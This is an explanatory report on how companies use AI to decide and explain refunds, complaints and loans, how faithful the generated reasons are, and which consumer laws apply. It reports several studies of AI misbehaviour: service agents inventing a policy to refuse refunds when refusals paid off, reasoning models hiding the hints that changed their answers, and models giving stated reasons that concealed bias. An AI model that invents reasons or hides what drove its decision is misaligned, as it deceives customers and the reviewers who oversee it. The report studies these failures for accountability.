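# Human Review of AI-Generated Reasons in Refund, Complaint and Credit Decisions

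## What does AI produce when a company decides on a refund, complaint or loan?

Retailers, banks, insurers and telephone companies decide whether to refund a purchase, uphold a complaint or grant a loan. Software has helped with these decisions for decades. Lenders, for example, use scorecards, which turn facts about an applicant into points. Large language models, the AI systems that produce text, now also sort incoming requests, make some decisions themselves and write the message giving the customer the outcome and the reason for it.

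Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have responded mainly by protecting consumers' access to a person. Depending on where they live and what they asked for, consumers may have a right to speak to an employee or to have the company reconsider an automated decision. Few of these rules mention the written reasons for a decision. Whether and how a person should check those reasons depends on what the AI produced. It may produce a label that sends an email to the returns department or a paragraph that explains why a customer was refused a refund, and these go wrong in very different ways.

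### One refund request, step by step

For example, a customer orders headphones for 180 euros from an online shop on 1 March. On 4 April she writes that they "don't work for me", says she has opened the box but never used them, and asks for her money back. The shop accepts returns of unused items for 30 days.

At intake, the shop's system turns her message into a case with a name, order number, product and request. A model then reads the message and produces a routing output, which is a label, priority or queue assignment that sends a request to a place or person for handling. Salesforce's *State of Service*, a survey report from a company that sells customer-service software, describes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own) that triage incoming cases and pass them to the right employee. The shop's model classifies "don't work for me" as a fault report and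 sends the request to the repairs queue. Two days later a technician opens it, finds nothing to repair and transfers it to returns.

The decision settles what the customer gets. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on retail returns, lists seven possible outcomes: a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a denial, a handover to a human employee, or a customer who gives up. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how to grade AI agents, requires a refund agent to verify who the customer is, look up the order, read the policy for that item and confirm eligibility before it moves any money. If the customer is not eligible, the agent must escalate the case. The headphones shop has no such escalation rule. Its system counts 34 days since the order, finds that the return period has passed and refuses the refund. It then logs the reason code "return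 period expired", a fixed entry in a list of grounds.

A language model then writes the customer a letter explaining why the company decided as it did. Such a text is a generated explanation. According to the letter, the shop cannot take the headphones back because they show signs of use, but nobody has inspected them, and they are still in her flat. The letter goes out by email, which completes delivery. The customer then asks the shop to think again, which begins the last step, reconsideration.

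People can enter this sequence at several points, and the terms for their roles are easy to confuse. Human access is a consumer's ability to reach a person at the company. From 1 January 2027, California will require large businesses to try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). That person need not have authority to change a decision. The bill defines a "customer service agent" only as a natural person who provides direct customer service or support on the company's behalf, according to a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609* (2026).

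Human review means that a person who can change a decision reconsiders it. An employee who only reads the decision letter back to a customer over the phone gives her access to a person, but does not review the decision. Review on request is human review that happens only if the customer asks for it after the decision.

A check before sending takes place earlier, with a person examining the generated explanation before the consumer receives it. FStech's *Complaint handling is the right place to put AI to work*, a trade-press opinion piece, describes how this can work for complaints. The AI writes a first draft of the final response, covering the issue, the findings, the decision and the next steps, and a case handler can review and approve it. At the headphones shop, such a check would have been the last chance to remove the sentence about signs of use.

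### What the two errors cost

The misrouting delayed the customer by two days. The technician could see from the request that it belonged elsewhere, and a transfer fixed the error without anyone having to ask why the model had sent it to the repairs queue.

The false reason leads her to dispute the wrong point. She photographs the headphones, with the cable still in its wrapping, and writes back that they are as good as new. An employee looks at the pictures and agrees with her, then either opens the order and finds that the refusal stands because of the date, or never opens it and pays a refund that the shop's rules do not allow. Either way, nobody has discussed the return period, on which she may have had an argument. Suppose the parcel took eight days to arrive and the shop's terms count the 30 days from delivery. Then she wrote on day 26, and the refusal was a mistake. She could have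 seen this at once if the letter had given the true reason instead of citing wear.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states the factors that produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. The headphones letter is plausible because shops do refuse used headphones and the customer had written that she opened the box, but it states none of the factors that produced the decision.

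| | Routing output | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What it asserts | That a certain team should handle the request | That the company decided for a certain reason |
| Who sees it | Staff and software; the customer notices a delay at most | The customer, and anyone to whom she takes the dispute |
| How an error comes to light | The receiving team gets a request it cannot handle | Someone compares the text with the record of the decision |
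| What a reviewer needs | The request and a list of the company's teams | The text, the facts of the case, the rule and the grounds the system applied |

For human review, the bottom row of the table matters most. Anyone who knows the shop can check a queue assignment in seconds. But a reviewer who has only the letter and the customer's emails can judge only whether refusal for signs of use sounds plausible in a case like this one. The decision record would expose the error, but the customer never sees it and the reviewer may not open it.

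A true reason may still be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) works through an application for US public housing. A family is barred from admission if it has net assets above $100,000 or owns a suitable home, and the family in the example was barred on both grounds. A language model with the rules and the application in its prompt cited only the assets when explaining the refusal. That explanation was true, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and applied again would be refused again because of the house. A reviewer therefore needs every ground that applied, and a log that records only the one that triggered the refusal is not enough. The same could happen with a refund request for headphones returned both late and worn.

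### Four ways to write the reason

How a false reason gets into a letter depends largely on what information reaches the letter-writing step. Companies can choose from four basic designs.

The simplest output is a fixed template. The decision system stores a reason code, which selects a sentence that somebody wrote in advance: "The return period for your order ended on 31 March." No language model is involved, so this is not a generated explanation. It can still be wrong if the system stored the wrong code or counted the days from the wrong date. But staff can read through the list once and know every sentence a customer could receive, and the customer with the late parcel would have known what to dispute. Such lists also suit US credit law. A lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice giving its principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among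 Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the requirement that reasons from a scoring system "relate only to those factors actually scored".

Templates read stiffly, so a company can use a language model to turn a reason code, such as "return period expired", and the relevant dates into a polite paragraph. Loans need an extra step because modern scoring models combine many inputs in ways that don't produce a ready list of reasons. Lenders can first run an attribution method, commonly SHAP, which divides a score among its inputs, and then pass the largest contributions to the language model.

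In a prompt printed in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the language model must write a narrative for the person affected by a decision. The prompt contains the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, the person's own figures with comparisons to the accepted group where these exist, the predicted probability of the adverse outcome and the threshold for that decision. It also lists protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, with a note that the prediction did not use them. The language model could therefore include information in the letter that is irrelevant to the decision.

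Rewording is probably the safest use of a language model in these decisions. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, gave three commercial models the ranked factors behind individual loan predictions, and the models almost always kept the correct set. But the models had to return a ranked list under strict format rules, which is easier than writing a letter. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that language models produce fluent text whether or not their input supports it, and that an unsupported credit rationale can be more persuasive than the correct one. It describes designs that restrict the prompt to a handful of factors and forbid the model from inventing numbers.

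A company can also skip the reason code, give a language model the customer's file and the outcome, and ask it for a justification. This may be the easiest design to build, since the letter-writing tool never has to connect to the inside of the decision system. It is also the most likely origin of the headphones letter. The prompt contained a refusal and a message from a customer who had opened the box, and the model supplied a reason shops often give for refusing opened headphones. In one of Arunkumar's test conditions, the models similarly see the request and the decision but not the policy. When Geng and colleagues withheld the ranked factors and asked the models to infer them, the match with the scoring model's actual factors was generally low. Neither the customer nor an employee who sees only the letter can tell whether it contains this kind of justification or a reworded reason code.

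In the remaining design, one model both decides and explains. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of sellers and buyers, includes a prompt that lets a model approve or deny refunds under a written policy and forbids it to state any period, condition or cost that the policy does not contain. The agents in *DRIP-R* likewise end each resolved request with an outcome and a reason. A reviewer can check such a reason only against the policy and the conversation, because there is no independent reason code.

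The decision may not be stable either. Borkakoty and colleagues built 400 scenarios on unclear passages in Amazon's return policy, such as one allowing returns of items in "unused condition", and ran them through four models. All four reached the same outcome in 4.2% of the scenarios. In repeated runs on a smaller sample, a model's average agreement with itself ranged from 28.6% to 69.5%. Human annotators also disagreed widely about which outcomes the policy allowed, so much of the difficulty lies in the policy. But a customer who is refused a refund in a firm sentence about "unused condition" cannot tell that the same model might have approved it on another run.

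A model that both decides and explains can also invent a reason to refuse. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as service agents whose employer gained from refusals. Each model first answered a neutral question to check whether it knew that the customer had a right to the remedy, and only cases with a correct answer counted. It then dealt with the customer under a private business objective that never mentioned lying. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 made no false claims in these cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in 52% to 54%, averaged over eight fields of customer service. In the paper's illustration, an agent refuses to refund a customer's card by inventing a policy about opened packages.

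The experiment used simulated customers and an artificial incentive, so its percentages don't show how often real shops' agents behave this way. The mechanism matters more. In the headphones case, the letter was false, but the company had a correct record of the decision. Here the agent refuses the customer by citing an invented policy, and if the customer accepts it, the company's files contain no truer reason.

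### Cases near the line

Some labels decide more than a destination. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) contains a simulated refund request for, as it happens, a wireless headset. Under that shop's policy, customers with a critical risk level, a flag or worrying internal notes do not qualify for a direct refund, and the agent must assign them to a supervisor. In form this is a queue assignment. For the customer it closes off the quick refund that other people get, because of a judgement about her past behaviour that she cannot see. By its own reading of the policy, the agent had to tell her only that the request needed specialised review. (In the recorded run, its message went on to list the concerns about past refund behaviour as well.)

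To test whether a label only sorts requests, a company can check whether a request in that queue can still reach every outcome it could have reached elsewhere, and about as soon. The repairs queue at the headphones shop passes because the technician could transfer the case. It would fail if the shop closed every repair case with no fault after two weeks without telling the customer, since a misrouted request would then in effect be refused. A label that fails this test works as a decision, and a company that treats it as sorting will give no reasons for it and offer no review. The distinction also matters legally, because Colorado excludes some routing and communication tools from its rules on automated decisions.

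Internal summaries can also introduce errors before the decision. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes AI agents that pull up the order history, calculate the refund amount and start the return while a human representative talks to the customer. Salesforce reports that in many service organisations AI agents summarise the conversation when they hand a case to a person. Suppose the summary of the headphones case wrongly reads "customer has used the item", and the representative refuses the refund on that ground and gives it in the letter. The letter is faithful, because use was the reason for the refusal, but its claim about the headphones is false. Checking the letter against the decision record would not reveal the error, because it was already in the summary when the representative decided.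 The summary is closer to evidence than to a routing output or a generated explanation, and a reviewer needs the customer's original message to catch the mistake.

A chatbot can also state a policy before anyone has decided anything. A customer asks whether she can return headphones after opening the box, the chatbot says she cannot, and she never files a request. She loses the refund, but a right to have decisions reviewed doesn't help her, because there is no decision and so no generated explanation of one. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, and that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for them. A reviewer needs only the text of the real policy to check such an answer, but finding the answer is harder because a customer who believes it has no reason to complain.

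### How widely companies use these tools

Vendors now sell AI for most of these steps. In late 2025, AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) advertised agents that could look up an order, process a refund and update the customer's record without human intervention. A year later, AWS added three more capabilities to its customer-service product, as PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported on 30 November.

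Salesforce surveyed 3,075 service professionals in 13 countries in March and April 2026, and 85% said their organisation used AI in some form. The share with agentic AI, which takes actions as well as answering questions, had risen from 39% to 66% in a year. Of the cases AI helps resolve, it resolves 40% without a human. Salesforce has an interest in the results, but the respondents came from outside panels and did not know who had commissioned the survey.

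The same survey found that 77% of companies with customer-facing AI let customers ask for a human representative at any point. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March, and 87% said companies with generative AI in customer service must provide access to a human.

More financial firms are using or developing AI for customer support than for credit decisions. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) drew on 352 financial companies, 203 of them fintechs (technology-based newcomers to finance). It found that 27% had fully deployed AI for customer support and 46% had it in pilot or development. For credit risk and underwriting, the figures were 26% and 28%. Including pilots, 82% of fintechs had AI customer support, compared with 67% of traditional institutions, so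 a sample with more banks would probably have shown lower numbers.

All these percentages depend on what respondents count as AI. The consultancy Roland Berger found that reported adoption in customer service fell between its 2024–25 and 2026 surveys, and attributed this to a narrower definition of AI. Some figures also include planned use. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an estimate that 80% of companies were using chatbots for customer service in 2025 or planned to.

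Writing the reasons for a decision hardly appears in these statistics as a separate activity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked about 28 uses of AI, from fraud detection to climate risk, and explaining a decision to a customer was not among them. A lender whose model drafts its refusal letters could have reported that under customer support, underwriting or regulatory compliance.

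## Does a generated explanation state the real reason?

Company statistics leave out the written reasons, so the evidence on their accuracy comes from experiments. Researchers know or can work out what drove a decision, and they compare it with the explanation. Results vary greatly with the system's design. Strong models that reword a correct list of factors rarely get a factor's effect backwards, while models that must guess the factors from an applicant's file mostly guess wrong.

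### How researchers measure faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure because it requires only human judgments. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers usually ask people for their view of an explanation, or compare the passages a model marks as important with those marked by human annotators. Neither method measures how the model reached its decision.

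Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the real reason for a decision requires an experiment on the decision. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compares the factors that an explanation implies were influential with the factors that really were. To identify the factors that really mattered, Matton has a second language model alter factors in the question and estimates how much the answer depends on each. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simpler test, which adds one factor to the prompt and checks whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the factor. An explanation fails if it omits a factor that changed the decision or cites one that made no difference.

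Such tests are indirect because nobody can observe a language model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions can differ. A yes-or-no test also misses any factor that made refusal more likely but not by enough to change the decision.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models makes their explanations of their own answers plausible by default, and that research has neglected whether those explanations are faithful to the model's actual reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Readers are more likely to suspect a false reason if it is also implausible.

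### A loan application that scores 620 points

With a credit scorecard, the lender knows exactly how each factor affects the score, so anyone who has the record can check the reasons in a refusal letter against it. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 640 points and finds its reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant who scores 680. Using most of her available credit (high utilisation) lowers one applicant's score by 35 points. A recent missed payment lowers it by 20 and a short account history by 10, while her income, which is slightly better than the reference applicant's, adds 5. Her score is 680 − 35 − 20 − 10 + 5 = 620, so the lender turns her down.

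A faithful letter lists high utilisation first, then the missed payment, then the short history. A letter that cites "insufficient income" is false, because her income raised her score, but it seems plausible because people expect lenders to consider income. She may spend months waiting for a pay rise before she applies again, when paying down her credit cards would have brought her score to 655.

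Subtraction works here because each factor lowers the score by the same number of points whatever the other factors are. In many modern scoring models, a factor's effect depends on the others. For these models, SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it.

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ factors. For any group of factors $S$, let $v(S)$ be the score of an imaginary applicant who has the refused applicant's values for the factors in $S$ and the reference applicant's values for the rest. With no factors switched, the score is 680, and with all four switched it is 620. The Shapley value of factor $i$ is

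$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula starts with the reference applicant's values and switches them to the refused applicant's values one factor at a time. It averages, over every possible order, the change in the score when factor $i$ switches. Four factors can switch in 24 orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ switch before $i$.

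In this scorecard, the bracket for utilisation is −35 regardless of which factors switched earlier. The fractions add up to 1, so the Shapley value of utilisation is also −35. By the same argument, the values are −20 for the missed payment, −10 for the short history and +5 for income. The four values add up to −60, the full change from 680 to 620.

Now suppose the lender deducts a further 30 points from anyone who has both a recent missed payment and a short account history. The applicant's score falls to 590. Whichever of the two factors is switched second triggers the deduction. Each is second in 12 of the 24 orders, so each is assigned half of the 30 points, or 15. The missed payment now has a Shapley value of −35 and the short history −25.

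This equal split is a convention, and other reasonable calculations give different numbers. For example, one could add a single factor to the reference applicant and measure how far the score drops, or remove a single factor from the refused applicant and measure how far it rises.

| Factor | Added alone to the reference applicant | Shapley value | Removed alone from the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
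| High utilisation | −35 | −35 | −35 |
| Recent missed payment | −20 | −35 | −50 |
| Short account history | −10 | −25 | −40 |
| Income | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Total | −60 | −90 | −120 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual gap of 90 points, which is a large part of their appeal. But the ranking depends on the column: utilisation comes first on the left, third on the right, and ties with the missed payment by Shapley value. The applicant would want to see the right-hand column. Without the missed payment she would have 640 points and the loan, whereas lower utilisation alone would take her only to 625. A letter that correctly followed the Shapley ranking could still lead her to pay down her cards, which alone would not get her the loan.

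### Why the ranking depends on the comparison

The choice of reference applicant matters just as much. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) takes its reference point from the applicants the model would accept, but there are many of those. For example, under the first version of the scorecard, without the extra deduction, the lender might pick someone who only just passed with 645 points. He also has high utilisation, and his income is slightly lower than the first reference applicant's. Compared with him, the refused applicant loses 5 points for utilisation, 20 for the missed payment and 10 for her short history, and gains 10 for income. She still scores 620, but utilisation is now the third reason instead of the main one.

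If the lender instead compared her with a high earner who scores 695 points but is otherwise identical to the first reference applicant, her income would count against her by 10 points. "Insufficient income" would then be a true but minor reason. Anyone who checks a letter needs to know which comparison the lender made, because a lender that can pick the comparison afterwards has some choice over which reasons it gives.

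Explaining a decision by comparing the applicant with everybody can fail altogether. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of Ruth, whose predicted chance of success is 0.73, just under what she needs for a loan. Her score is slightly above the data's average of 0.7, so Shapley values measured against that average can't explain why she fell short.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares most declined applicants with 50 people who narrowly passed and averages the results, so that the explanation depends less on any one comparison. It tries two ways of choosing the 50, one that represents the near-passing group broadly and one that favours people who resemble the applicant in the characteristics the model uses. According to the paper, the Shapley rule gives no reason to prefer either. The paper groups the inputs into six blocks. A block's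 value generally differs from the sum of its fields' values, so how a lender groups its data can also affect which reason comes first.

Attribution methods also disagree with each other. LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records the model's predictions for them and fits a simple linear formula to those predictions. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* ran both methods on a model built from 32,581 loan applications. Eight factors appeared in both methods' overall top ten, but only one appeared in both top threes. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh.

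The same model shows a problem that no choice of method or reference will fix. One of its inputs was the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflected interest rates and past defaults, so SHAP ranked a past default sixteenth of 17 factors. A letter that follows the attributions would leave out the default, although it had affected the outcome through the grade.

Checking a letter against attributions compares it with only one of several defensible rankings, so errors in the order of factors deserve some tolerance. Citing a factor that helped the applicant as a ground for refusal is a more serious error, provided that the reference used for the attributions stays fixed.

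### When a model rewords the reasons

If a language model receives the correct factors and only has to put them into words, any mismatch between the letter and the factors comes from the writing. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* measured how often this happens. Five models each wrote explanations for 100 refused applicants from German Credit, a data set of loan applications from the 1970s, and for 300 people in education and employment data. The prompt included the direction of each of the three main factors. Another model extracted the claims from each text without seeing the correct answers, and the researchers compared the claims with those answers. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

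The German Credit results were as follows.

| Model | Wrong figures | Wrong direction | Wrong rank | Main factors omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 7.3% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 39.5% | 26.0% | 5.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 8.3% | 32.2% | 29.7% | 9.0% |

These are shares of individual claims, and each letter makes several, so the share of letters with at least one error can be higher. Most ranking errors put the right three factors in the wrong order. Most direction errors (86% across all the data sets) were of the "insufficient income" kind. In German Credit, for example, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in an applicant's favour, for reasons peculiar to the data. GPT-4o mini never described such values correctly,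 while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. In the weaker model, general associations about credit seem to have overridden the numbers in the prompt.

Models also invented reasons when the prompt contained none. In a third of the school cases, all three main factors favoured the student, and the unfavourable prediction came from smaller factors that the prompt left out. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B then described strengths as risks and told students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini told people with outside job offers that they had received few. A company risks this kind of error when it gives the language model only the top three factors. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the four factors in the prompt accounted for 72.3% of the total attribution on average, so the prompt omitted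 more than a quarter of it.

GPT-4o mini was wrong more often for women than for men. In its German Credit letters, it put the checking account first whatever the SHAP ranking was. The checking account was the true main factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, and the model identified the main factor correctly for 90% of the men and 65% of the women. Hiding the applicants' sex from the model would not fix this error, because it comes from their other data.

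*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* examines a single explanation, written by a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The applicant wanted to borrow a full year's income for a business venture, and the size of the loan was by far the largest factor against the application. The explanation omitted the loan size and listed the applicant's age, income and venture plans as raising the risk, when all three had lowered it. One case from a weak model can't show how often such errors occur, but the prompt was written with the usual precautions.

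In tests by Geng and colleagues, the models that copied ranked lists made only one mistake in 3,000 attempts, writing "2 months" instead of "2 years" in the name of a factor. But the lists did not state whether each factor helped or hurt, so these models could not get that wrong.

### When a model guesses the reasons

Language models are much less accurate when companies give them only the customer's file and the outcome. When Geng and colleagues asked for the four most important of 24 factors without supplying the ranking, the language models identified on average 6% to 23% of the scoring model's actual top four, depending on the language model and the type of scoring model. Picking four factors at random would match about 17%. For the simpler scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did clearly worse than random, probably because they chose factors that usually matter in lending,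 while this scoring model gave more weight to other factors. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to 18% to 52%.

Rule-based decisions are easier to explain if the language model can read the rules. Arunkumar had 20 models explain refusals under seven rule systems, including US food assistance and student aid. When the prompt included the policy text, 74% to 97% of explanations cited a reason the system had recorded, depending on the model. Arunkumar then withheld the policy from Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of the openly available models. The share of its explanations that gave the person a way to reverse the refusal fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% for public housing.

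Models still omitted reasons even when they had the rules. Some refusals had several grounds, and where the explanation of such a refusal stated at least one true reason in full, 37% of the time the person would have been refused again after fixing everything it cited. The newest commercial models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, avoided this in 92% to 99% of cases, but their average fell to 84% when four or more independent grounds applied. Three much smaller models averaged 95% once Arunkumar gave them the complete list of reasons from the rule system. A weak model given the full list can therefore do about as well as a strong one that has to work the reasons out, which suggests that a company should focus on connecting the letter-writing step to the decision system.

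### When one model decides and explains

Researchers have mostly tested models' explanations of their own decisions by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the decision and checking whether the model mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they gave models misleading cues, such as attributing an answer to an authority figure. The cues shifted the answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hints into multiple-choice questions for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning,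 so the detail in an explanation isn't evidence that it is honest.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer was correct. Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size made little difference. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a statement that they had given the same answer before.

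None of these percentages is very reliable on its own. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same cases raised Young's overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. The finding that every model sometimes left out what had changed its answer is more reliable.

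For customers, the gap between a model's reasoning and its final answer may matter more. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword searches are crude, and a final answer may leave out the hint simply because it is short. But a refusal letter resembles the final answer, so a company that keeps only the letter may lose the better record of the decision.

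Quiz questions with planted hints are very different from loan applications. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that such tests measure one known cue at a time. It adds that researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, for example when a model answered yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to real decisions, having seven models approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One language model proposed factors that might sway the decision, and another wrote two versions of each application that differed only in one of those factors. The researchers looked for factors that shifted approvals but were cited in the models' reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the two versions got different decisions.

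Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, without giving sex as a reason. Both versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured formally written applications by 3 to 4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the outcome. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the first and as outweighed by other strengths in the second.

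The effects are small, so the factor made no difference for most applicants. Where it did, a reviewer would be unlikely to notice, because the debt-to-income ratio in the letter is correct, relevant to a loan, and confirmed by the application. The reviewer would need the second version of the application to see that something else decided the case.

A fixed list of reason codes does not ensure that the stated reason is the real one if the deciding model also picks the code. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small models real mortgage applications that US lenders had denied, and asked them to approve or deny each one and choose among nine standard reasons. Each application appeared twice, once with its actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with a mostly White one of similar relative income. The prompt contained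 no credit history, so a refusal that cited it could not have been giving the real reason. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history in 52.6% of its refusals for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, and in 45.9% for the same applications with a White neighbourhood.

Another model, Mistral-7B, chose the code "other" in 51.3% of refusals for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 7.7% for the White versions. Telling the models to be fair tended to widen such gaps. The models were small and the applications contained little information, and the researchers suspect that fuller financial data might have weakened the effect of the neighbourhood. Still, a company could pass such a code to a second model to reword politely, and a reviewer who compared the letter with the code would find that they matched.

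Refusals often rest on something missing, such as a receipt or proof of income. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested reasons of this kind. Small open models chose between short profiles, mostly of films or people, and named a fact supposedly missing from a profile they rejected. In about 32% of specific rejections, the profile did contain the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length did. A second group showed no such effect. If AI service agents behaved like the second group, a customer could send in the missing receipt and it would make no difference.

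*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's explanation of its decision helps predict how it will behave in other cases, which an explanation unrelated to the decision would be unlikely to do. But the same paper also reports a failure. When asked whether a car should swerve in a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose not to, citing a principle of inaction. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, both models chose to swerve. Explanations that are right more often than not may be useful to someone designing a test of the model, but a person who receives one refusal has only that one explanation to rely on.

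### Do people report their own reasons any better?

People also misreport the reasons for their decisions, so it may be unfair to hold generated explanations to a higher standard. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, gave its quality as their reason, and denied that its position had affected their choice.

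Lending also offers some evidence, though it is less direct. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of confidential US mortgage data from 2018 to 2021, which found that lenders reported the unspecific reason "other" more often, and insufficient collateral less often, for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants. This does not prove that anyone misstated a reason, since the two groups may have differed in ways the analysis could not capture, and software had a part in many of these decisions. But it gives little support to the idea that reasons were reliable before language models began to write them.

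The comparison with a human decider is fairest where a decision rests on judgement, as when a case handler weighs a complaint. Neither the handler nor a language model in the same role has a complete record of what determined the decision. The comparison is much weaker for the loan at 620 points, where the lender's system holds the exact deductions and a template could print them. It doesn't hold for a model that guesses reasons from the file, because that model is like an employee who has to justify a colleague's decision without being able to ask her why she made it.

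## Does the right to reach a person include a review of the reasons?

A customer who doubts the reason in a refusal letter usually tries to speak to somebody. New laws in California, Spain and the European Union make that easier, but none of them clearly requires the person who answers to re-examine the reasons. Spain's law comes closest because it also requires the company's written reply to give precise and complete reasons for a refusal. But a language model may write that reply, and nobody has to check it before the customer receives it.

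| Law | Who must comply | How fast a person must respond | What that person must do | Rules on outcomes or reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609, from 1 January 2027 | Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Within 15 minutes, or by appointment within one business day | Provide customer service or support | None |
| Spain's Law 10/2025, with a deadline of 28 December 2026 | Basic services of any size and other large companies | In under three minutes on average, for 95% of requests | Answer in real time and, on request, transfer the customer to a supervisor | Precise and complete reasons for a refusal |
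| California's AB 578, since 1 January 2026 | Food delivery platforms | "Promptly", if automation fails | Address the concern | Conditions for a refund |
| EU Directive 2023/2673, since 19 June 2026 | Firms selling financial services at a distance | No fixed time | Intervene at the consumer's request | Explanation of the contract on offer |

### California's 15-minute rule

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. According to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), he wanted people to spend less time "running in circles with customer service chatbots".

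AB 1609 covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide, and protects customers whose account address is in California. It applies to paid services but not to free services with an option to pay. In April the bill covered only businesses that offered a chatbot. The final text has no such condition, so a large company that answers its phone with a recorded menu must comply too.

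A customer's request for a person triggers the right, whether or not the company has decided anything. During its normal customer service hours, a business must let customers ask for an agent through a common command, a menu choice or a spoken request. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. Pharmacies can instead return a call within one business hour. Once the customer is connected, the business must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour, including time in escalation queues.

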